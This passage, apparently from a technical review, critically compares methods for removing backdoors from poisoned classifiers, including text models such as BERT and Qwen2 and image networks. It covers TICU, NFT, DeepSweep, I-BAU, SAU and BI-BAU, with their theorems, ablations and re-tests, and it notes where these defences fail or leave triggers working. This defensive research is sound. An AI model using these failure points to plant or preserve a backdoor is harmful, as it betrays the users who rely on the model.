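Every method failed on AG News with Mistral. TICU's gap was 31.70 points, which still counts as one of its 30 wins because RGA's was 32.58. The Mistral comparisons also warrant some caution because the competing methods' ASR has a standard deviation of exactly zero in all nine settings, although their triggered accuracy varied between runs.

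The gap can also be unfair to TICU, because doing better than the retrained network widens the gap. On triggered accuracy alone, TICU beat the rival in 35 settings, but on ASR it did so in only 17. Against syntactic triggers, TICU's ASR was higher than the rival's in 14 of 15 settings.

A high ASR on rewritten sentences doesn't always mean that a backdoor remains. On HSOL with a syntactic trigger, BERT had an ASR of 47.55% after TICU, but its triggered accuracy was 74.65%, almost the same as the retrained network's 74.77%. Chapagain and colleagues don't report the retrained network's ASR, but it would be close to 50% if that network made most of its mistakes on posts outside the target class.

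The ASR of 60.30% and triggered accuracy of 95.29% reported for DistilBERT can't both be right. Before the repair, an ASR of 100% came with a triggered accuracy of 49.98%, so about half the HSOL test posts are outside the target class. Misclassifying 60.30% of that half would mean getting about 30% of all posts wrong, which limits triggered accuracy to about 70%. A triggered accuracy of 95.29% would require an ASR below 10%. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch, since an ASR of 6.03% is in line with the neighbouring results. No other TICU result in the table has this problem.

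With BERT and DistilBERT, TICU changed the backdoored network's clean accuracy by less than 0.6 points, and clean accuracy was higher than with the rival method in all 18 settings. In seven of them, TICU also had a lower ASR, so it did better on both measures. In the other 11, its ASR was higher.

### Where the gain comes from

Chapagain and colleagues also removed each of the three added terms in turn. Removing the prediction term raised ASR in every configuration they tested. Removing the representation term generally did less harm. Removing the anchor did the most harm, raising ASR from 9.33% to 40.93% for Qwen2 on AG News with a word trigger, and from 47.55% to 89.54% for BERT on HSOL with a syntactic trigger.

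This is surprising because the anchor pulls the weights back towards the backdoored network, so removing it should make the backdoor easier to erase and reduce clean accuracy somewhat. Liu and colleagues saw that pattern when they made BAERASER's penalty much weaker relative to the unlearning terms. ASR for BadNets on CIFAR-10 fell from 9.99% to 2.20%, and clean accuracy fell from 80.47% to 77.76%.

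One possible explanation is that training without the anchor became unstable. A network that assigns every text to the target class satisfies both invariance terms perfectly, because the trigger does not change its output, but its ASR is 100%. The clean term should prevent this but may not always do so. Clean accuracy would show whether the networks collapsed in this way, but the ablation reports only ASR.

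The anchor is unlikely to explain TICU's lead over RGA, because RGA also penalizes drift. The paired copies are a more likely source, but the experiments omit the obvious control, which would keep the same triggered copies, true labels and anchor but drop the invariance terms. It is therefore unclear whether matching predictions works better than the plain relabelling in Neural Cleanse.

TICU also contains no ascent, so its results show how well augmented pairs work as a replacement for ascent-like methods. Testing whether augmentation improves ascent would require adding correctly labelled triggered copies to a method that uses ascent, while holding the detector, the anchor and the clean data fixed.

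## Fine-tuning on mixed images when the trigger is unknown

Stamping requires the trigger or a usable reconstruction of it. Neural mask Fine-Tuning (NFT), which Nazmul Karim and colleagues proposed in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, requires neither. The defender blends clean images with one another and fine-tunes the suspect network on the blends. NFT is the clearest example of using ordinary augmentation to make a network unlearn a backdoor.

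They start from the idea behind stamping, that a triggered image with its true label is simply an augmented image. A defender who knew the trigger pattern $\delta$ could minimise the stamping term from the previous section, which is the average of $\ell(y_i, f_\theta(x_i+\delta))$ over $N$ clean images, where $\ell$ is the loss on one image. Karim and colleagues call this the ideal purification loss. NFT replaces it with the mixup loss, averaged over all pairs of clean images:

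$$L^{\text{mix}}(\theta)=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{N}\mathbb E_\lambda\,\ell\big(\tilde y_{ij},\,f_\theta(\tilde x_{ij})\big),$$

where $\tilde x_{ij}$ and $\tilde y_{ij}$ are the mixup of images $i$ and $j$ and of their labels, with random weight $\lambda$.

Training on the blends should weaken the backdoor even though none of them contains the trigger. The argument is that the mixup loss equals the ordinary loss on clean images plus two terms that grow with the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. Minimising the mixup loss therefore flattens the network around clean images, so that a small change to the input moves the output less, whereas the backdoor relies on a small change, the trigger, moving the output a lot.

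### What the theorem covers

Karim and colleagues turn this into a theorem for networks with two classes. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for class 1, and let the loss be $\ln(1+e^{f(x)})-y f(x)$ for a label $y$ of 0 or 1. The theorem states that the mixup loss is an upper bound on the ideal loss (strictly, on a second-order approximation of it), provided that:

- near each image, the network is linear with no constant term, so that $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$
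- every image has a norm of at least $c_x\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares
- the trigger's norm is at most $\varepsilon = R\,c_x\,\mathbb E[1-\lambda]\,\sqrt d$, where $R$ is the smallest cosine of the angle between an image and the gradient at that image (in absolute value, which the published formula omits).

The first condition holds for networks built from ReLU units only if the neurons have no biases, which is rarely true in practice. The third is easier to judge with numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, so $\sqrt d\approx55.4$, and a symmetric distribution for $\lambda$ makes the average of $1-\lambda$ equal to 0.5. The other two constants are assumptions. With pixel values from 0 to 1, take $c_x=0.5$, which suits an image of average brightness and is too generous for a dark one,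 and $R=0.1$. Then

$$\varepsilon = 0.1\times0.5\times0.5\times55.4\approx1.4.$$

The white 3×3 patch changes 27 values. Its norm is $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$ on a black corner and 2.6 on a mid-grey corner, so the theorem covers neither. Covering the black-corner case would require an $R$ of about 0.37, so the gradient at every image would have to noticeably resemble the image itself. The Blend trigger in the NFT experiments, random noise at 20% strength, has a norm of roughly 4.

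The theorem covers only triggers that don't work, so better constants wouldn't help much. Under the first condition, $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ is the distance from an image to the point where the predicted class changes, and $\varepsilon$ is at most half that distance for every image. The proof also assumes that the network responds no more steeply to the trigger than to clean images. A trigger with norm $\varepsilon$ can then change the score by at most half its value, which is never enough to change the predicted class. This assumption is reasonable for a network that has already been repaired but false for a backdoored one, because the backdoor relies on a steep response to the trigger.

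A smaller problem is that the mixup loss can't get close to zero, because no network can be certain about a label that is 60% one class and 40% the other. With two equally common classes and $\lambda$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, its minimum is 0.25. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so even the minimum mixup loss would allow the network to misclassify up to 36% of triggered images.

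Mixing images could miss a backdoor altogether. Suppose a first-layer filter responds only to the trigger, like the ones Gu and colleagues found in their digit classifier. The filter turns on when a weighted sum of pixels exceeds a threshold, and the sum for a blend of two images lies between the sums for the originals. Any two clean images fall below the threshold, so their blend does too. Mixup then gives the defender no information about that filter, and any repair has to happen in later layers, where the trigger's signal passes through neurons that clean images also use. The theorem is more a motivation for NFT than a guarantee, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

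### Training masks instead of weights

A defender with a few hundred clean images who retrains every weight can easily overfit. NFT leaves the weights alone and gives each neuron (in these networks, each convolutional filter) a mask, a single number that multiplies all of the neuron's weights. The network in the running example has about 11 million weights but only about 4,800 filters. The procedure is:

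1. Set every mask to 1, which leaves the network unchanged.
2. Mix clean images, compute the loss, and adjust the masks by gradient descent. Biases and the first layer's masks stay fixed.
3. Clip each mask in layer $l$ to the range from $\mu(l)$ to 1.
4. Repeat for 100 epochs.

The full objective is

$$\min_M\; L^{\text{mix}}(\theta\odot M)+\eta_c\,\|M_0-M\|_1,\qquad \mu(l)\le m\le 1,$$

where $M$ holds the masks, $M_0$ their starting values of 1, and $\theta\odot M$ is the network with its masks applied. The lower limit is $\mu(l)=\alpha e^{-\beta l}$. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.5$, a filter in the second layer keeps at least 29% of its strength, one in the fifth layer at least 7%, and one in the tenth layer can drop to half a per cent. Karim and colleagues let the later layers change more because they found that the backdoor mostly affects those layers.

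The last term is the regulariser, which penalises every mask for moving away from 1, so a mask moves only if that lowers the mixup loss by more than the penalty. The coefficient $\eta_c$ is 0.0005 divided by the number of clean images per class, so the penalty is stronger when there are fewer clean images.

Karim and colleagues apparently chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by comparing results against a real attack, which a defender couldn't do. The choice matters only moderately. Across nine combinations, the ASR of LIRA, an attack that learns an almost invisible trigger, ranged from 1.53% to 5.23%.

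### Results on fourteen attacks

On CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoning for most attacks and 500 clean images for the repair, NFT lowered ASR by an average of 95.56 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.81. The figures for I-BAU, which trains the network against adversarial perturbations that stand in for the trigger, were 88.10 and 4.66, although it had five times as much clean data. NFT was therefore more precise on average. It also took 28 seconds, compared with 93 for I-BAU. In this selection of the results, each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent:

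| Attack | Before | I-BAU | NFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.96 / 100 | 85.96 / 2.84 | 90.82 / 1.74 |
| Blend | 94.11 / 100 | 89.10 / 3.81 | 93.17 / 0.31 |
| SIG | 88.64 / 100 | 83.60 / 0.37 | 87.16 / 0.12 |
| WaNet | 92.29 / 98.64 | 89.24 / 3.18 | 89.65 / 2.38 |
| Composite | 90.17 / 93.20 | 85.63 / 45.11 | 87.97 / 21.60 |
| Feature space | 90.78 / 100 | 87.42 / 66.70 | 88.56 / 6.21 |

The last two attacks account for most of the difference in ASR. The composite attack's trigger combines features from ordinary images, and the feature-space attack's trigger is a change of visual style. Without these two, the average remaining ASR is 3.8% for I-BAU and 1.9% for NFT. NFT's advantage in clean accuracy is more consistent, since it holds for all fourteen attacks.

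NFT did well on larger datasets too. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes, it reduced ASR by 94.03 points and accuracy by 2.84.

A much simpler method also did well, though. Plain fine-tuning of all the weights on the same number of clean images left an average ASR of 6.0% across nine of the attacks, compared with 2.7% for NFT. In Neural Cleanse, fine-tuning on clean images had barely weakened the poisoned networks, but it lasted only one epoch, and here it lasted 125. Most of the fall in ASR therefore needs neither mixup nor masks. Plain fine-tuning cost more accuracy, leaving an average of 87.4% on seven of those attacks, against 90.4% for NFT. (For the other two, the reported accuracy after plain fine-tuning is higher than before it, and in one case higher than that of a network trained on clean data, which is hard to believe with 500 images.)

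### What mixup adds

NFT differs from plain fine-tuning in several ways at once, so those comparisons can't isolate the augmentation. An ablation does. Karim and colleagues ran NFT with and without augmentation, keeping the masks, layer limits and regulariser, on 10 or 100 clean images. Each cell again gives clean accuracy and then ASR:

| Attack | Clean images | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
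| Input-aware | 10 | 81.86 / 11.91 | 80.51 / 4.83 |
| Input-aware | 100 | 89.53 / 10.59 | 90.08 / 1.72 |
| WaNet | 10 | 83.10 / 10.36 | 83.58 / 4.41 |
| WaNet | 100 | 89.68 / 7.81 | 89.15 / 2.96 |
| LIRA | 10 | 81.05 / 12.23 | 82.72 / 5.18 |
| LIRA | 100 | 88.74 / 9.16 | 89.34 / 2.04 |

Adding mixup to NFT lowered ASR by an average of 6.8 points. Clean accuracy was 0.2 points higher on average, and higher in four of the six settings. In those four, NFT with mixup did better on both measures, so it was more precise. Karim and colleagues summarise the results as a fall of about six points in ASR with some loss of clean accuracy, but on average there was no such loss.

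The accuracy differences are too small to mean much. A separate experiment in the same paper, also with ten images and the input-aware attack, gives NFT an accuracy of 83.10% and an ASR of 6.91%, compared with 80.51% and 4.83% in the table. These results are apparently for the same setting but differ by more than two points on both measures, so a half-point difference in accuracy is probably noise. The drop in ASR is much less likely to be noise, since it is about 5 to 9 points every time.

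The same ablation removed the other parts of NFT one by one. These are averages over the six settings:

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full NFT | 85.90 | 3.52 |
| Without mixup | 85.66 | 10.34 |
| Without the regulariser | 79.53 | 3.56 |
| Without the layer limits | 85.01 | 4.91 |

Mixup removes more of the backdoor while the regulariser protects clean accuracy, and their effects barely overlap. When NFT beats I-BAU by three points of clean accuracy, little of that gain comes from augmentation, because the network would have been nearly as accurate without it. Augmentation instead makes unlearning more precise, removing more of the backdoor for the same loss of clean accuracy.

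Without mixup, loosening the regulariser probably wouldn't reduce ASR as much as mixup does, even if the defender accepted a greater loss of accuracy. With mixup on, making the regulariser 200 times weaker lowered the remaining ASR by only 1.4 points and reduced accuracy by 0.66 points. Mixup lowered ASR by about five times as much, with no measurable loss of accuracy. A higher learning rate or longer training might do better than a weaker regulariser, but the ablation doesn't vary those.

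Mixup helped less when Karim and colleagues added it to other repairs. One of these, reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), is relevant to combining augmentation with gradient ascent. It runs gradient ascent on clean images to make the network forget its ordinary task, then uses the network's recovery of that task to identify backdoor neurons, which it prunes. Averaged over four attacks, strong augmentation lowered RNP's ASR from 9.0% to 4.7% and its clean accuracy from 89.1% to 85.2%. Another repair, FT-SAM, fine-tunes all the weights with an optimiser that favours solutions where small weight changes hardly affect the loss. Augmentation lowered its ASR from 3.7% to 3.1% and its accuracy from 88.9% to 87.9%. With both methods, augmentation removed more of the backdoor but also did more damage to accuracy, so neither the augmented nor the original version is more precise.

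### Which augmentation to use

Replacing mixup with another augmentation can make NFT fail completely. Against Blend, mixup left an ASR of 0.31%, while CutMix left 99.58%. Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, and AugMix, which combines several altered versions of one image, both left 100%. CutMix was only somewhat worse than mixup against BadNets and SIG, where it left ASRs of 7.42% and 6.31%.

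This is likely because Blend is a kind of mixup. The attack adds a second picture at 20% strength and labels the result entirely as the target class. Mixup also adds a second picture, at various strengths, but at 20% it leaves 80% of the label with the original class. A network that learns this rule learns to resist faint overlays in general. CutMix and Cutout change rectangles, so they don't train the network to resist overlays. In the training-time experiments by Borgnia and colleagues, CutMix usually did better than mixup, but most of the triggers were patches. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell which augmentation resembles it.

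Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSweep*, had earlier tried to settle the choice by experiment. They assembled 71 image alterations and three backdoored networks whose triggers they knew, then proceeded as follows:

1. Apply each alteration to 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each network. Discard it if clean accuracy is 70% or lower on any of the three.
2. Keep the six alterations that leave the lowest average ASR. These were three kinds of median filter, which smooth out isolated pixels, and three distortions that move pixels around.
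3. Apply all six to 10,000 clean images and fine-tune the backdoored network on them for five epochs.
4. Find the combination of the six that best suppresses the trigger when applied to incoming images, and keep applying it for as long as the network is in use. The search settled on two filters and one distortion.

Qiu and colleagues then tried the same recipe on five attacks they had not used in the search. Across all eight attacks, average ASR fell from 95.4% to 5.3%, and average clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 83.1%. NFT lost far less clean accuracy, though the attacks and networks were different.

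Fine-tuning alone, without step 4, was erratic. It removed a watermark trigger from a face recogniser entirely, but left a square trigger on the same dataset with an ASR of 100%. Altering the incoming images as well reduced that to 1.5%. The square trigger's backdoor was evidently still in the network, and the filters were damaging the trigger before it reached the network. Filtering can be a good defence, but it isn't unlearning, and anyone who copied the repaired network without the filters would get a working backdoor.

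Karim and colleagues' objection that DeepSweep's defender has to know the trigger is a little unfair, given the five attacks outside the search. The defender does need examples of similar attacks, though. All five used a square patch or a watermark, and the search had already included a watermark and a small pattern in the corner. Qiu and colleagues don't promise protection against fundamentally new kinds of trigger, and they exclude triggers that are natural parts of a scene, such as a pair of glasses. NFT avoids the search by always using mixup, but the Blend results suggest that mixup also works better against some triggers than others.

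### A less favourable re-test

Results from the inventors of a method often look better than later ones. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, tested NFT on 288 backdoored networks, covering eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Each cell below gives the median loss of clean accuracy, relative to the backdoored network, and then the median ASR, in per cent:

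| Clean images per class | NFT | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 / 48.6 | 19.0 / 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.8 / 52.0 | 3.6 / 4.8 |
| 100 | 1.4 / 34.5 | 0.0 / 3.3 |

The backdoor still worked about a third of the time in the median case with 100 images per class, twice what Karim and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 in their main experiments. FT-SAM, which uses no mixup, did better on both measures at 10 and 100 images per class. Karim and colleagues had found the opposite ranking.

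Some of this may be due to harder conditions, since the re-test includes lower poisoning rates, which can make fine-tuning less effective, and datasets with 43 and 200 classes. NFT's results also varied widely with the architecture and the attack, although Karim and colleagues had reported success on several architectures. Tuning could matter too, because Karim and colleagues had changed the learning rate and number of epochs between datasets, and Dunnett and colleagues were testing NFT as a competitor to their own method.

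The re-test doesn't show that mixup itself fails, because the weak point may be learning masks from a little clean data, whatever the augmentation. RNP and AWM, which also learn masks, did even worse in the re-test, with median ASRs between 66.5% and 80.6%, although both had left less than 10% on average in the NFT paper. Testing this explanation would require running NFT without mixup, and fine-tuning all the weights with mixup, on the same 288 networks. Nobody seems to have done either.

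Masks can work under these conditions if the defender has a closer approximation of the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues' method also learns masks, but it searches for perturbations that make the network misclassify clean images and trains the masks to undo their effect. Its median ASR was between 4.2% and 5.6%. Its loss of clean accuracy was larger than NFT's, ranging from 6.5% with 100 images per class to 17.3% with two.

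## Adversarial perturbations as stand-ins for the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can compute a substitute for it. For each clean image, the defender searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the current network misclassify the image, adds this perturbation, and trains the network to give the true label. Training changes the network, so the defender has to keep searching for new perturbations. This is adversarial training, which researchers first developed to protect ordinary networks against deliberately misleading inputs.

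The perturbed images are augmented data, just as mixed or stamped ones are. Random augmentation lowers the average loss over many alterations $\delta$, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst alteration in an allowed set $S$:

$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_\theta\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big).$$

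The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves the pixels a step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change beyond the limit, and repeats. A random perturbation has almost no chance of producing a white square in the corner, but PGD is far more likely to find something with the same effect, because the backdoor makes it unusually easy to change the model's prediction from "frog" to "aeroplane".

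Wei and colleagues prove that if the perturbation set $S$ contains the trigger, the share of images that the trigger sends to the target label can't exceed the share that at least one perturbation in $S$ can make the model misclassify. Unlike the theorem behind mixup, this bound covers triggers that work, but it can be very loose. In one run on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the two shares differed by 96.41 percentage points. The backdoor was nearly gone, but almost every image still had a perturbation that made the model misclassify it. Training against all of these perturbations damages clean accuracy.

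### I-BAU: one perturbation for every image

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*. It looks for a single perturbation that fools the network on all the clean images at once, as a BadNets patch does:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

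Neural Cleanse first finds a trigger and then trains the network against it. But the worst perturbation depends on the network's weights, so it can change during training. Simply alternating between searching and training would work if every search found the worst perturbation exactly, but real searches stop early. In 20 runs of simple alternation, the attack success rate (ASR) fell erratically and varied a lot between runs.

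A toy example shows what goes wrong. Let single numbers stand for the weights and the perturbation, with $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, which gives a loss of $\theta^2/2$, so the correct gradient for training is $\theta$. If the search stops halfway, at $\delta=\theta/2$, and the defender treats that perturbation as fixed, the gradient is only $\theta/2$. I-BAU adds a term for how the perturbation would respond to a change in the weights:

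$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{d\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}.$$

Here $d\delta/d\theta=1$ and $\partial H/\partial\delta=\theta/2$, so the extra term supplies exactly the missing half. The correction is exact here because the toy loss is quadratic. In general, the formula for $d\delta/d\theta$ is exact only where $\partial H/\partial\delta=0$, and the correction vanishes there, so I-BAU uses the formula as an approximation. The approximation seems good enough, since ASR fell quickly and more smoothly in the same experiment.

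With only 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, I-BAU reduced the ASR of a watermark trigger on 20% of the training data from 99.96% to 4.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning had almost no effect on the backdoor, and neural attention distillation reduced accuracy to 36.14%. A method that reconstructs triggers with a generator reached a lower ASR, 1.12%, but an accuracy of only 69.51%. With 2,500 images, I-BAU lost less than three points of accuracy and left an ASR of 6.96%, so having less data mainly reduced accuracy.

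A single shared perturbation suits a trigger that looks the same on every image. I-BAU still left ASR at 63.36% when Wei and colleagues tested it against the input-aware attack, and in Karim and colleagues' comparison with NFT, it also failed worst on less uniform triggers. Trigger variation can't be the whole explanation, though, because I-BAU left even BadNets at 98.31% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Unlearning only the shared perturbations

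Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), from Wei and colleagues, computes a separate perturbation for each image and keeps a copy of the original backdoored network for comparison. A perturbation that fools the current network can then do one of three things to a frog:

| Backdoored network's answer | Current network's answer | Could it be a working trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Aeroplane | Yes |
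| Frog | Truck | No |
| Aeroplane | Truck | No |

If the patch originally caused this frog to be classified as an "aeroplane" and still does, both networks must predict "aeroplane". The other two rows show ordinary weaknesses of the current network, and fixing them has no effect on the backdoor. SAU therefore searches for perturbations that raise the loss of both networks and make their predictions agree.

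The training step is unusual too. SAU trains on clean images with their true labels, but on a perturbed image $\tilde x$ it minimises

$$-\ln\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the backdoored network's wrong answer. This makes $\tilde y$ less likely without naming the right class, so SAU combines adversarial augmentation with something close to gradient ascent. Unlike plain ascent, the loss can't fall below zero.

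An ablation on Tiny ImageNet separates the search from the training step. These are averages over BadNets, Blend and an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger, in per cent:

| Perturbations | Training step | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Away from the old wrong answer (SAU) | 51.13 | 0.67 |
| Shared | Towards the true label | 37.41 | 0.75 |
| Any | Away from the old wrong answer | 52.93 | 55.48 |
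| Any | Towards the true label | 46.58 | 18.06 |

Searching for shared perturbations makes the gentler training step enough to remove the backdoor, and that step preserves accuracy. With true labels, however, using shared perturbations lowered accuracy by a further nine points, presumably because they are harder to resist.

Like ascent, that step has the drawback of raising every other class in proportion to its current probability. In the earlier three-class example of a patched frog, two steps of size 1 make "truck" the top answer at 49%, with "frog" at 10%. Something similar may have happened on VGG19, an older convolutional network. SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.08%, but the network classified only 32.77% of patched images correctly. Neural Cleanse, which trains on true labels, left an ASR of 1.00% and a triggered accuracy of 88.01%. On PreAct-ResNet18, SAU's triggered accuracy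 for BadNets was 88.81%, so the problem depends on the network.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the attack success rate averaged 2.51% after SAU and 15.32% after I-BAU. SAU also preserved more clean accuracy, which started at 91.04% and averaged 90.41% after SAU and 88.87% after I-BAU.

SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, leaving an ASR of 85.75%. On a 0-to-1 scale, the warp changed some pixels by 0.348 on average, while SAU allowed changes of at most 0.2. SAU can still remove triggers that exceed this limit, as it did with BadNets patches that exceeded it by far more. Wei and colleagues suggest that a perturbation within the limit can have much the same effect inside the network as a trigger that exceeds it. Allowing several kinds of perturbation, including small distortions of the image, lowered WaNet's ASR to 0.15% but reduced accuracy from 54.65% to 51.14%.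 Distortions alone removed WaNet but left BadNets with an ASR of 99.81%. Choosing the allowed set $S$ therefore involves guessing what kind of trigger was used, much like choosing between mixup and CutMix.

The timing of adversarial training also matters. Wei and colleagues tested a method that applies it from the start, on the poisoned data. The BadNets attack still had an ASR of 92.49%, and accuracy was only 74.42%. At that stage the training labels still include the attacker's, so perturbed copies of a frog image with the trigger patch are also labelled "aeroplane".

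### Learning, backdooring and unlearning as three tasks

SAU and I-BAU both look for perturbations that behave like the trigger, but neither specifies how closely they must resemble it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to specify this in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Continual learning is the study of networks that learn one task after another, and its main problem is normally catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task wipes out an old one. Here the defender wants the network to forget only the backdoor task.

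Zhu and colleagues treat the network as first learning to classify clean images, then learning the backdoor, and finally unlearning it. Networks usually learn the backdoor first, however, within a few epochs. To justify changing the order, they trained a network on the BadNets attack in both orders and got similar accuracy and attack success rates. But BadNets is a favourable case because its backdoor interferes little with ordinary classification.

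Let $f_c$, $f_b$ and $f_u$ be the network after each task, with weights $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$. Unlearning is complete if

$$f_u(x)=f_c(x)\quad\text{for every clean input and every triggered input.}$$

This standard is much stricter than a low ASR because a patched frog image must get the same answer that a network trained without the poison would give. That rules out trigger shifting unless the clean network would make the same mistake. The standard also gives unlearning a definite end point, which gradient ascent lacks, although a real defender has no clean network $f_c$ to compare with.

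Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for unlearning by assuming that outputs change linearly with the weights. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, unlearning changes the output for $x$ by $g(x)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_b)$. This change must be zero for clean inputs and cancel the backdoor's effect for triggered ones. Reversing the weight change that the backdoor caused, so that $\theta_u-\theta_b=-(\theta_b-\theta_c)$, does both. Unlearning should therefore move the weights in a direction opposite to the backdoor task and orthogonal to the clean task. Abdelraheem and colleagues use the same idea when they subtract task vectors.

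Zhu and colleagues call this condition necessary, but they prove only that it is sufficient, so it is best read as a design rule. For triggered inputs, complete unlearning requires $g(x)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_c)=0$. Returning exactly to $\theta_c$ satisfies this equation, as does any other set of weights whose difference from $\theta_c$ is perpendicular to the gradients $g(x)$.

For the added images, the rule means that the backdoored network should classify the perturbed frog as "aeroplane", and a clean network should still recognise it as a frog. A frog with the real patch meets both requirements.

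### Orthogonality and linearity

The rule is hard to follow when the backdoor and the clean task overlap. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues define two properties that help predict which attacks defences can handle.

Orthogonality describes how independently the network learns the backdoor and the clean task. It is the angle between the gradient for triggered inputs and the change in the weights from learning the clean task. At 90° the tasks don't interfere. Zhang and colleagues count about 70° or more as orthogonal, and the angle for a BadNets network was 78.79° at the end of training. If the angle is $\alpha$, undoing one unit of the backdoor also moves the weights by $\cos\alpha$ units along the clean direction, which is 0.34 units at 70° and 0.87 at 30°.

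A backdoor is highly linear when a single flat boundary, meaning one weighted sum and one threshold, can separate triggered inputs from clean ones. A backdoor with low linearity needs a more complicated boundary, so the backdoor is harder to find by looking for an unusual cluster or direction.

Zhang and colleagues found existing defences especially weak against attacks that score low on either property. The composite attack scores low on both. Zhu and colleagues list Refool, SIG and Narcissus as other attacks with low orthogonality. Refool adds a fake reflection to the image. SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks, so the network learns the trigger together with real features of the target class.

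### How BI-BAU finds its perturbations

The method that Zhu and colleagues built on this rule is Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU). It has to estimate two unknowns, the clean network and the perturbed images, each of which would be easier to find if the other were known. Expectation-maximisation is a standard way to handle this. It fixes a guess for one, improves the other, and then swaps:

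1. Start with the backdoored network as the first guess at the clean one, and keep a second copy unchanged.
2. Hold the current network fixed. For each clean image, run 20 steps of PGD to find a perturbation that makes the unchanged copy answer with the target label, while the current network still recognises the true class. Favour perturbations that move the image's internal features in the backdoor's direction.
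3. Hold the perturbed images fixed. Train the current network to give them their true labels, along with the clean images.
4. During that training, penalise changes to weights that matter for clean images, and reward changes to weights that matter for the perturbed ones.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved network.

If the target label is unknown, step 2 instead finds perturbations that cause any wrong answer. They may change a pixel by at most 25 on a 0–255 scale, about half of what SAU allows.

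### Results and costs

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 2,500 clean images. The BI-BAU column is for the version that doesn't know the target label. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent:

| Attack | Before | I-BAU | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.00 / 99.70 | 89.86 / 1.50 | 84.83 / 2.40 | 88.06 / 1.10 |
| Blend | 90.98 / 100 | 89.96 / 46.40 | 85.52 / 8.00 | 88.27 / 0.20 |
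| WaNet | 87.28 / 99.90 | 82.46 / 2.80 | 80.08 / 1.82 | 86.63 / 1.20 |
| Refool | 91.25 / 99.30 | 85.06 / 12.30 | 85.31 / 3.10 | 87.24 / 4.10 |
| SIG | 88.81 / 99.44 | 85.81 / 93.62 | 82.56 / 35.22 | 78.29 / 0.51 |
| Narcissus | 91.18 / 99.78 | 88.68 / 99.68 | 85.86 / 10.30 | 82.30 / 2.24 |
| Average of eight | 89.91 / 99.64 | 86.78 / 33.77 | 83.82 / 9.96 | 85.60 / 1.41 |

BI-BAU beat SAU on both measures for five of the eight attacks and on average. Its lead in ASR is largest on the clean-label attacks, where it also loses the most accuracy, 10.5 points against SIG and 8.9 against Narcissus. The theory predicts this loss, because removing a backdoor that shares features with the target class also disturbs the class itself. Against SIG, some users might prefer adversarial pruning (ANP), which kept 83.87% accuracy with an ASR of 11.95%.

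These results depend on knowledge that a defender wouldn't have. Zhu and colleagues chose the learning rate and two other settings according to the type of attack. One of these settings, $k$, limits how far the perturbation can move an image away from its clean features. They set it to 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG and Narcissus. Lower values generally reduced both ASR and clean accuracy. A defender would have to pick one value without knowing the attack or its ASR.

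The figures also vary between experiments, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. In another set of results for apparently the same setting, BI-BAU's accuracy after BadNets was 83.74% instead of 88.06%, and its ASR for Narcissus was 9.86% instead of 2.24%.

An ablation on four attacks tests how much the theory adds to plain adversarial training:

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
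|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.12 | 5.32 |
| With the terms that protect the clean task | 87.08 | 10.15 |
| With the terms that target the backdoor | 80.82 | 3.00 |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.16 | 1.60 |

The full method removed more of the backdoor than plain adversarial training but lost another point of accuracy. Its extra terms make a much bigger difference when an attacker tries to revive the backdoor after the repair.

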